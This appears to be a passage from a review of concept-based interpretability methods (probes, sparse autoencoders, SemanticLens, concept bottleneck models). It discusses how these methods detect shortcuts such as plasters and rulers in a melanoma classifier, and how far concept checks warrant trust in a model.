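Training the probes on these similarities avoids the need for hand-made labels. *CE-FAM* (2025) learns concepts from convolutional networks with the help of a vision-language model. It uses the activations of every layer, because the later layers may have lost simple features such as colour. A language model can even write the list of concepts, as *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) describes, but the list must still include "octagonal" for there to be a probe for it.

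The alternative is to extract features first and name them afterwards. A sparse autoencoder writes a list of activations x as

x = Σ aᵢvᵢ + b + ε

where vᵢ is the direction of feature i, aᵢ is its strength, b is a constant and ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues allowed at most 64 of the 30,000 features to be active for any one image. To name a feature, they averaged the vectors of the images that activated it most and chose the phrase with the most similar vector. A shortcut that nobody expected can therefore still show up as a feature, though perhaps under the wrong name.

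*CFM* (2026) trains its autoencoder on small patches of each image, so its features also show where in the image a concept appears. This recovers some of the information that Net2Vec gets from masks.

### Comparing neurons with a list of expected concepts

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, turned this kind of naming into an audit. They applied SemanticLens to individual neurons, but it would also work on the features of a sparse autoencoder. It has five steps:

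1. For each neuron, collect the images that activate it most (usually 30) and crop out the parts that contribute almost nothing to its activation.
2. Run the cropped images through a model such as CLIP and average their vectors. The neuron now has a vector θ that can be compared with text.
3. To search for a concept, type in a phrase and rank the neurons by how similar θ is to the phrase's vector.
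4. To audit a class, write one list of valid concepts and another of spurious ones, and find each neuron's best match on both lists.
5. Trace the class score back through the layers to measure how much each neuron contributes to it.

A neuron's score for the valid list is

a_valid = max over v of [cos(v, θ) − cos(v₀, θ)]

where v runs over the vectors of the valid phrases and v₀ is the vector of an empty text. Suppose a neuron in the sign network has a cosine of 0.27 with "octagonal", 0.18 with "coloured square" and 0.20 with the empty text. Its valid score is 0.07 and its spurious score is −0.02, so it counts as valid. If both scores were below zero, a person would have to look at the neuron's images.

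Dreyer and colleagues first tried the search on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They searched for "watermark" and found neurons that respond to text printed over photographs, although nobody had labelled any watermarks. They found no neuron that matched the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford, and took this to mean that the network had not learned them. This is weak evidence, because a concept can be spread over many neurons and CLIP may be poor at recognising cattle breeds.

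The researchers then audited the class "ox". Neurons for curved horns and rough fur contributed to the class score, but so did neurons for carts, palm trees and Indian people. Some of these neurons had matched nothing on an earlier list, and the researchers identified them by looking at the images.

To test the result, they generated pictures with these spurious features and no ox. With only one feature present, the network's "ox" score still separated these pictures from real photographs of oxen with an AUC above 0.98. With all three, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half the pictures. The high ranking may not be a mistake, since few ImageNet classes fit a man pulling a cart under palm trees. The comparison with a second network, VGG-16, is more convincing. The audit had linked palm trees to "ox" only in the ResNet, and adding palm trees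 to the pictures affected the ResNet much more than VGG-16.

Dreyer and colleagues also examined 26 other classes, using only lists of valid concepts. In every class, some of the important neurons matched a background or another spurious feature, such as snow for "shovel" and children for "screwdriver". The result depends on how they wrote the lists. The valid list for red foxes includes "running through snow", and the one for piers includes "open water view", so the same kind of background can count as valid for one class and spurious for another.

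### Plasters and red skin in a melanoma classifier

Medicine has more settled lists of the concepts a task requires. Dermatologists check a suspicious mole for asymmetry, an irregular border, varied colour, a large diameter and change over time (the ABCDE rule). Dreyer and colleagues turned the rule into phrases such as "ragged border" and audited a VGG-16 that distinguishes melanoma from other skin lesions. For the comparison with text, they used a version of CLIP trained on skin images.

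The network had neurons for valid signs of melanoma, including a blue-white veil and irregular streaks, but also for red skin, blue plasters and rulers. Red skin and plasters contributed strongly to the answer "other", so a plaster beside a melanoma could make the network more likely to miss it. Rulers contributed slightly more to "melanoma".

Dreyer and colleagues tried two repairs. In one, they deleted 40 of the 512 neurons in the last layer before the output. In the other, they retrained the network after removing the affected photographs and adding artificial plasters, rulers and red tints to others at random. Both repairs improved accuracy on clean test images, and accuracy for melanoma rose from 71.4% to 72.8%.

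The repairs gave different results when the researchers added these artefacts to the test images. After deletion, a red tint still lowered accuracy on the non-melanoma images by more than 20%. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive. The 40 neurons evidently weren't the only ones that responded to red skin, so an audit can find some of the neurons for a shortcut and miss others. The tint also changes the colour of the lesion itself, which is a legitimate sign, so the shortcut may not explain the whole drop.

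Even this list needs judgement. "Larger than 6mm" is a valid concept and "ruler" is a spurious one, but a ruler in the photograph is sometimes the only way to tell how large a mole is.

### Reading the connections between features

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (September 2026), Chen, Li and Peng used a cross-layer transcoder to examine how features in different layers of vision transformers influence one another. Like the transcoders used on Othello networks, it reproduces the calculations of a network's neurons with sparse features, but each of its features can also contribute to later layers.

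Its weights are fixed after training, so the strength of a connection doesn't depend on the image. For features s and t,

w = d · e

where d is the sum of the vectors that s contributes to the layers between them, and e is the vector that t responds to. Some pairs have a large w although they are almost never active together. Chen and colleagues therefore multiplied w by the share of the data in which both features are active. The result is a map of connections that they call a global concept circuit.

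To test the map, the researchers set ten features that feed into each of 50 ImageNet classes to their average activations. The table gives the accuracy for three networks. DINO learned from unlabeled images, and the supervised transformer learned from ImageNet's labels.

| Network | Unchanged | Ten random features | Ten largest w | Ten largest weighted w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60% | 66% | 48% | 22% |
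| DINO | 76% | 73% | 67% | 62% |
| Supervised transformer | 70% | 66% | 60% | 44% |

Removing random features changed accuracy by up to six points, and improved it for CLIP, so small differences in accuracy are weak evidence that a feature matters. Still, the features with the largest weighted connections clearly mattered most in CLIP and the supervised transformer.

The method flags a feature as a likely shortcut if it is strongly connected to a class but rarely active in images of that class. In the supervised transformer, it flagged graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird". Both match shortcuts that earlier researchers had found. But two examples aren't enough to tell how many shortcuts the method misses or how often it flags a useful but rare feature.

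The rule also has a serious flaw in that a shortcut can be counted as part of the concept, because any feature that is both strongly connected and common in images of the class is labelled "causal". If every stop sign in the data had a coloured square beside it, the square would be counted as part of the stop sign concept. Chen and colleagues combined images from three collections to reduce this risk, but this helps only if the shortcut is rare in some of them.

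Chen and colleagues also tried to remove a shortcut from a classifier that had learned to recognise waterbirds partly by the water behind them. They averaged out the features that appeared in the circuits for only one of the two backgrounds. Accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 71%, compared with 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder, while accuracy for landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. The same changes could occur if the classifier had become more likely to answer "waterbird" in general. Results for landbirds on water would help rule this out, but they reported only the two groups on land. This experiment also needed labels for the backgrounds.

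### Planted shortcuts in sound

Researchers rarely have a complete list of the shortcuts a network has learned from photographs. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) planted shortcuts in audio classifiers so that they would know what to find. They trained the classifiers on recordings in which one kind of sound always occurred with another, such as applause with laughter. They then tested each classifier on recordings with and without the second sound.

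Their method silences short segments of a recording and trains a random forest to predict the classifier's output from which segments are silenced. It keeps the most important tenth of the recording, which six audio-language models then describe. A language model condenses the descriptions of 30 recordings into a few concepts per class and keeps those on which at least three of the six models agree. None of these steps uses the classifier's activations.

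The scores in the table are the average of the recall for the target sound and for all the other sounds.

| Target | Companion | Score with companion | Score without | Concepts found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | laughter, applause |
| Bird | wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Car | man speaking | 0.90 | 0.77 | male speech, car engine |
| Liquid | woman speaking | 0.85 | 0.58 | speaking, water splashing |
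| Dog | clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

The method clearly identified the shortcut in three of the four classifiers that had learned it, but it described the wind only as a "continuous sound". A person who listened to the recordings could probably work out that it was wind.

Bolaños and colleagues stress that the companions never appeared among the concepts for classifiers trained without them. However, the target recordings used to train and test those classifiers did not contain the companions. If the explanations used the same data, the method could not have found laughter, whatever the classifier had learned. A better control would be to explain the clean classifiers on recordings with laughter. The dog recordings provide a control of this kind, because they contained clocks that the classifier did not rely on, and the method did not report the clocks.

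### When are wrong labels harmless?

All these methods depend on another model to label or describe concepts, and that model makes mistakes. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, June 2026) shows when such mistakes matter. A concept bottleneck model scores each concept and then derives its answer from those scores alone. The post-hoc kind adds a concept layer to an already trained network, so it is essentially a set of probes followed by a new final step.

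Training on machine-made labels leads to the right probe if the labels are accurate. It can also do so with inaccurate labels if, for every activation,

average of (machine label − true label) × activation = 0

Suppose a vision-language model labels a sign "octagonal" whenever it can read the word STOP. Its labeling errors then occur on signs where an activation for lettering is high, so a probe trained on these labels learns to detect lettering. Errors unrelated to the activations would largely cancel out.

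Even randomly flipped labels don't quite meet this condition, because an image can wrongly lose its label only if it contains the concept. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, an ideal probe would still be right but less confident, with an output of 0.75 for a clear octagon and 0.25 for a clear circle.

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this on artificial images, each showing one object of known shape, colour and texture. They added 25% random noise to the true labels and compared these with labels from three models: CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO, which detects objects from text descriptions. The last column of the table shows how often the concept scores gave the right class when a fixed, correct rule replaced the trained final step.

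| Source of labels | Concepts correct | Class correct, trained final step | Class correct, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels with noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained final step gave almost perfect answers even when the concepts were wrong, because it could learn what the faulty scores stood for. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the concepts are correctly named. On ordinary photographs, random concept vectors did nearly as well as named ones. The 85% for Grounding DINO is also misleading, because each object has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so a probe that nearly always predicts "absent" is usually right.

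The labelling models would probably do better on photographs than on these images of simple shapes on a white background, but CLIP also makes systematic errors on natural images. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues looked for features that contributed strongly to a match between an image and a phrase but had little to do with the phrase's meaning. They found hundreds, many linked to compound nouns, words with several meanings or text visible in the image. For example, a researcher who uses CLIP to find images of cranes (the birds) for a probe may well get images of building sites.

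Checking the condition requires true labels, so machine-made labels don't remove the need for human work. Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest ranking labelling models by how strongly their errors correlate with the network's activations. In their experiment, Grounding DINO ranked first because it had the lowest average correlation (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3). Yet its concepts led to the right class only 4% of the time under the fixed rule, so the ranking is not reliable. *Concepts Worth Having* instead corrects machine-made labels with a small number of human ones. For the sign network, it would make sense to hand-label unusual signs, such as octagons without lettering.

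Another of their checks needs no concept labels for the task. They trained a simple classifier to tell the images in the concept dataset from those in the task. The more easily it could separate them, the worse the probes did on the task's images, with a correlation above 0.9. The check also applies to hand-labelled datasets, and is easy to run before trusting a probe on new images.

### Stable explanations of the wrong thing

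In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) tested whether machine-made concepts stay the same when something irrelevant is added to an image. They used 40 photographs of the retina and three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, produced one set of concept scores, and a vision-language model produced the other. The researchers divided each photograph into about seven regions, blacked out different combinations and recorded how the scores changed. They then used a surrogate model to estimate which regions mattered for each concept.

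They repeated this after adding a date or a hospital logo to the photograph, and measured the overlap between the two explanations in the same way as IoU. For MedSAM, the overlap was 0.96 to 0.98 for the optic disc with a date added, but only 0.25 to 0.43 for blood vessels with a logo added. An irrelevant mark can therefore change where a concept appears to come from, even if the structure is unchanged.

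The vision-language model's explanations for lesions were almost perfectly stable when a date was added, with an overlap of at least 0.98 in all four image collections. But they located the lesions little or no better than guessing, with accuracy scores of at most 0.54, where guessing scores 0.5. An explanation that always highlights the same wrong region is perfectly stable, so stability is useful only alongside a test of accuracy.

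The experiment is small, and seven regions are too coarse to isolate a tiny lesion. It tested only the tools that extract concepts, so it shows how those tools can fail but not whether a diagnostic network relies on dates or logos.

### What about language models?

Some of these tools, including sparse autoencoders and cross-layer transcoders, came from research on language models. Probes and ablation also work on language models, as the experiments with parts of speech showed. Mollapour and colleagues describe a related method that changes the words of a prompt and fits a surrogate to the changes in the output. It identifies which words affect the output, but not which concepts the model derives from them.

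Text can provide some labels without hand annotation. *Capsule Lens* (2026) groups occurrences of related words in different contexts and treats each group as a concept. It obtained 1,026 concepts from general texts and 18 from school mathematics problems, including arithmetic operations and units of measurement. Another 43 concepts used meanings that people had annotated. Word groups are imperfect labels because a problem can require addition without containing "plus" or "sum", so a probe trained on such words may detect the words rather than the operation.

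An audit like the one for melanoma is harder to transfer to a general-purpose language model. Dreyer and colleagues leave applying SemanticLens to generative models for future work. This would require a suitable model for comparing features with text, as well as a list of the concepts the audited model needs. Dermatologists can provide such a list for melanoma, but nobody can write a complete one for a general-purpose language model, because its users can ask it to do almost anything.

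A reviewer can still list the required concepts for one narrow task, such as solving arithmetic problems or finding a particular kind of security flaw. A reviewer can also search for a concept that should not affect an answer, such as a loan applicant's nationality, and test whether changing it changes the output. Sparse autoencoders can suggest concepts for either purpose, but they extract only what a model encodes, so they cannot show which concepts it should encode. A required concept missing from their features may still be in the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reproduce.

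## What does a check say about whether to trust the model?

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines trust and trustworthiness separately, because people can trust a model that doesn't deserve it and distrust one that does. A model is trustworthy if it is able to do some particular thing, which the paper calls a contract. A person trusts the model if they believe it will fulfill the contract and accept the risk that it won't. The contract has to be explicit, because a model can fulfill one contract but not another. For example, we could trust the system that identified horses by a copyright tag to label more pictures from the same source, but not pictures from anywhere else.

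Trust in a model is warranted if it depends on the model's ability, so that it would fall if the model got worse. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who trusts a model because of its polished interface. Well-funded projects often have both a good interface and a good model, so the user may be right that the model is good. The trust is still unwarranted, because it wouldn't change if the model got worse and the interface stayed the same.

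A probe score can be about the same whether or not a model deserves trust. In the experiment with coloured squares on traffic signs, the octagon probe scored about as well on the networks that depended on the squares as on the one that did not. So trust based on that score would have been unwarranted even for the network that did not depend on the squares.

Jacovi and colleagues write that trust in a model can be warranted by how it behaves in tests or by how it reaches its answers. The second source requires that the user understands the model's process and that it matches what they already know about doing the task well. Concept checks concern this second source, so they need a reader who knows the task. Someone without medical training can follow a small tree for diagnosing melanoma and still not know whether its questions are the right ones.

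### What each result leaves open

The table lists the conclusion that each result of a check invites, other possible explanations, and tests that could help to decide between them.

| Result | Tempting conclusion | Other explanations | Further tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe finds a required concept | The network has learned the concept and uses it | The probe responds to something that accompanies the concept; an untrained network would score as well; the network encodes the concept but ignores it or combines it wrongly | Inputs that separate the concept from its companions; an untrained baseline; ablation |
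| The probe does not find a required concept | The network lacks the concept | Wrong layer, poor labels or too few examples; a code that a linear probe can't read; a task that doesn't need the concept after all | Other layers, labels and probes; inputs that the network can get right only with the concept |
| An irrelevant concept appears in the tree | The network uses a shortcut | The concept has the wrong name; it accompanies a concept that the network does use; the tree picked it by chance | Trees from other samples; the same input with and without the concept |

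*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) gives an example of the first problem. When researchers covered the part of an image that contained a concept, concept bottleneck models still predicted some of the hidden concepts, and must have inferred them from the rest of the image. Such predictions are often right, so they can raise a concept score. But a sign network that inferred an octagon from the look of a junction would be dangerous wherever a stop sign stood in an unusual place.

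A check can also lead to unwarranted distrust. Probes barely detected the numeral 30 in the ordinary sign networks, yet the networks recognised signs well. A reviewer who rejected the networks because of the probe results would have been reacting to a fault in the probes.

Whether a shortcut matters depends on the contract. A network that uses the sea to recognise ships may be adequate for a camera on a harbour wall but useless in a dry dock. Other contracts forbid the model from using a concept. If a lender promises that its model ignores applicants' nationality, evidence that it uses nationality shows a breach, even if its decisions are accurate.

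### Does the list of concepts leave anything out?

Even if a network encodes and uses every concept on a reviewer's list, something else may also affect its answers. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a score for how much of a network's accuracy a set of concepts can account for. They reduce each input to its concept scores, train a small network to turn those scores back into activations, and feed the result through the remaining layers of the original network. The completeness score is

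η = (A_concepts − A_guess) / (A_network − A_guess)

where A_concepts is the best accuracy they can reach from the concept scores alone, A_network is the accuracy of the full network and A_guess is the accuracy of guessing. If the network is right 95% of the time, the concept scores give 86% and guessing gives 50%, completeness is 0.36/0.45, or 0.8.

A list of concepts can have a low completeness score even when it is nearly right. For the "mismatched sign" (red or octagonal but not both), colour alone was no better than guessing, so the list {red} has a completeness of 0, while {red, octagonal} has a completeness of 1. Yeh and colleagues show that the same can happen with any number of concepts when just one is missing. A low score therefore means that the list is incomplete, but it may lack only one concept.

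They tested the idea on artificial images for which they knew the right list of concepts. Each of 15 shapes appeared in an image with a probability of one half, and every label depended only on the first five. If a reviewer listed the other ten, probes might well find all of them in the activations, since the shapes are plainly visible, but completeness would be close to 0. If the reviewer listed four of the five relevant shapes, the model could represent and use every listed concept while the fifth still changed some of its answers.

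Yeh and colleagues also built a method that searches for concepts with high completeness. People who looked at its example patches identified all five relevant shapes, while those who looked at patches from four other methods identified an average of 2.8 to 3.9. On a network that classified film reviews with 90% accuracy, the method found four concepts with a completeness of 0.97. That corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%, so the concepts miss very little on average. When the researchers added phrases typical of the most negative concept to the reviews, the network's average score fell from 0.52 to 0.10, which is direct evidence that it responds to such phrases.

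High completeness does not rule out a shortcut. On the signs with coloured squares, shape, colour and symbol together determine the right answer, and so does the square alone. A list of concepts that omits the square could therefore score close to 1 on those images even if the network relied only on the square. The formula also counts correct answers, not answers that match the network's, so the concepts and the network could make different mistakes. A complete set can also contain shortcuts. In a network that recognises animals, the method identified grass as important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats.

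### Changes after the test

According to Jacovi and colleagues, a test justifies trust only if the test data is representative and correctly labelled, the conditions of use don't change much afterwards, and the measure reflects the contract. The conditions of use can change even when the model doesn't, for example when winter comes or a car gets a new camera.

An experiment with playing cards shows that a concept score may reveal little about such a change. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) describes two models trained to read blackjack hands. Each model first predicted concepts, such as the player's total, and then the best move. The first model got 99.8% of the concepts and 98.9% of the moves right. The second was trained on a pack with differently drawn aces and sevens, which was meant to make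 it fail on standard cards. It still got 96.4% of the concepts right, but only 81.3% of the moves. Most of the concepts are probably absent from any one hand, so a model can get nearly all of them right and still miss the one that decides the move.

The concept detector can also fail. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a sparse autoencoder feature for refusing requests, which researchers had used chats to identify in a language model. The feature did not generalize to text from web pages. A reviewer who relied on it there could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the model, even though the model had not changed.

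### Do explanations lead people to trust the right models?

To measure how much of people's trust in a model is warranted, Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring that trust before and after making the model better or worse. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) varied the quality of the explanation in a related experiment, described in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* In a randomised trial, 1,058 people guessed ages from photographs of faces. Some had no help, some saw a network's prediction, and some also saw a saliency map. The good maps came from the same network and highlighted features such as the eyes and wrinkles. The faulty ones either came from a second network that had learned a shortcut in the background or were random patches away from the face.

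Participants' guesses were off by an average of 10.0 years without help and 8.4 years with the prediction alone. Adding a map gave an average error of 8.0 years for good maps, 8.5 for shortcut maps and 8.7 for random ones, and none of these differences was significant. The maps did not significantly change trust either, which Chu and colleagues measured by how close people's guesses were to the prediction. Participants rated the random maps 4.7 out of 7 for being clear and reasonable, and the good maps 5.4.

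Participants had some reason to ignore a bad map, because all the predictions came from the same fairly accurate network. One participant noticed that the maps missed the face but followed the predictions anyway because the ages sounded right. However, faulty maps did not significantly reduce trust even when the prediction was wrong. The trial does not rule out modest effects, such as good maps moving guesses about a year closer to the prediction.

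Saliency maps show which parts of an input a network used, but not which features it detected there, so explanations based on concepts might work better. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised trials that tested this with 705 people. Participants either identified fraudulent emails or told two species of sparrow apart. The models used six concepts for each task, such as "time pressure" and "striped chest", and were right on eight of the ten items each person saw. The table shows how often people answered correctly.

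| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

The three kinds of support did not differ significantly, and people who saw concepts did only slightly better than the model alone. The emails the model got wrong are the important cases for warranted trust. On those emails, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer (p = 0.047). The sparrow trial found no significant difference of this kind.

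About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. Those who did reached 86% on the sparrows, significantly more than the 79% reached by people shown only the answer, although they may have been more motivated. Overall trust in the model did not differ significantly between the groups in either trial.

In Furby and colleagues' blackjack study, concepts brought the moves of 104 lay participants closer to the model's suggestions. Accuracy also rose, from 84.6% to 91.0% with the better model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with the worse one. Each group had only 13 people, and the one-sided test gave p = 0.042, so this is weak evidence of a benefit.

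Furby and colleagues also asked 12 people with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten images each, with help from a model that was right on seven of the ten. The experts agreed with the model on 82% of the images where they left its concepts unchanged, and with its first answer on 66% of the images where they changed some. The researchers take the 82% as a sign that the experts trusted the model too much. But the experts may have changed concepts mainly where the model already looked wrong, so we can't tell whether changing them made anyone more careful.

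Other studies of clinicians mostly ask whether explanations increase trust. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) found that explanations in dermatologists' own terms increased their trust. A review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, found that explanations increased trust in four of seven medical imaging studies and had little or no clear effect in the other three. Another review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reports promising results from six studies of concept-based explanations. In one, seven radiologists who used interactive concepts on prostate scans reported better understanding and trust. In another study, ten radiologists gave poor ratings to maps of important image regions for the same kind of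 scan. Both groups were very small, and higher trust is desirable only if the same explanations would have lowered trust in a worse model.

Another problem with trials that use surrogate trees is that someone could have good reason to trust the tree without having any reason to trust the original model. *ReShap* (2026) asked 50 people to predict the moves of a surrogate decision tree in the video game Ms. Pac-Man and to rate their trust in the tree. The tree played better than the trained policy it was compared with.

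### Concept checks in a safety argument

For driving systems, the decision to trust a network should rest on more than one person's impression. Manufacturers have to show that the risk of harm is low enough, typically with a safety case, an argument backed by documented evidence. *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (Schwalbe, 2022) explains that this is hard for neural networks because engineers have little experience with them on the road, the networks make new kinds of errors, and inspectors can't read them like ordinary code.

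Many safety requirements involve concepts that the network does not output, as in Schwalbe's example "eyes usually belong to an obstacle". Probes can supply these concepts, as in the rule tests on pedestrian detectors. Schwalbe divides a network's possible failings into poor generalisation, lack of robustness and faulty internal logic. Concept checks are mainly meant to find faulty internal logic, which ordinary accuracy tests can easily miss.

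In such an argument, a check can support a narrow claim, for example that a detector encodes legs in a similar way for near and distant people. It can't establish how often the detector will miss someone. Tests of behaviour can estimate that rate, but rare failures require very many tests. To be 95% confident that a network fails on fewer than one in a million inputs, we would need about three million independent tests without a failure, all on inputs like those the car will meet. Evidence about what the network has learned could give some reason to expect good behaviour on untested inputs, but nobody can yet turn it into a failure rate.

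The evidence also has to fit the claim. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) requires evaluations to measure the safety concern they are meant to address. An average score for "leg" over all photographs is poor evidence about half-hidden pedestrians at night. Schwalbe also concludes that a convincing safety argument needs further kinds of evidence.

### Judging an explanation by its predictions

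Lee and colleagues argue that interpretation can itself be a form of evaluation if its claims meet three standards. Each claim must be falsifiable, hold when researchers repeat the analysis or use different inputs, and predict behaviour that nobody has observed yet.

Their example is a translation model that has to choose a gender for "the doctor" in Spanish. Suppose that in its training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that leads to the masculine form could then stand for "doctor" or for "man", and sentences like those in the training data can't show which. Two new sentences could help decide, since a neuron for "doctor" should respond to a female doctor and a neuron for "man" should respond to a male nurse. The two interpretations have very different consequences for whether the model is biased.

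Lee and colleagues rated four families of methods against the three standards, and none met all of them. They rated probes as reproducible and possibly also falsifiable and predictive. The reproducibility rating seems generous, given that Ramaswamy and colleagues got nearly unrelated vectors for the same concept from two image collections. Lee and colleagues rated concept bottleneck models as falsifiable but not predictive, and sparse autoencoders as not reproducible.

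If the goal is to predict a model's behaviour, we could skip the interpretation and test the behaviour directly. Chanda and colleagues report that Ghassemi and colleagues hold roughly this view for medicine, arguing that thorough internal and external validation can establish that a model is reliable without the problems that explanations bring. One such problem is confirmation bias. If a map highlights the lower left of a mole and a doctor finds a suspicious feature there, the doctor will tend to assume that the model used that feature, although it may have used something else nearby.

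The traffic-sign experiment supports testing behaviour, because an ordinary test on photographs without squares immediately revealed what the probes had missed.

But someone had to know about the squares to choose that test. Lee and colleagues point out that researchers have often found shortcuts by chance or intuition, after models had already passed the standard tests. Testing a network at a second hospital would not reveal that it relies on rulers if both hospitals photograph suspicious moles with a ruler. An audit like the one that found neurons for plasters and rulers can suggest a possible shortcut to test for, and the test then shows whether the network relies on it.

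Chanda and colleagues reply that validation alone does not give doctors the transparency they need to build justified trust in a system. A doctor has to decide about one patient at a time, and a model's average accuracy does not show which of its diagnoses to doubt. This is a good argument for explaining individual answers, but a weaker one for checking a network's concepts before anyone uses it. A fairer comparison for judging such checks would give two teams the same budget and the same networks with hidden faults. One team would use only behavioural tests, the other would also use concept checks, and the measure would be how many faults each team found.
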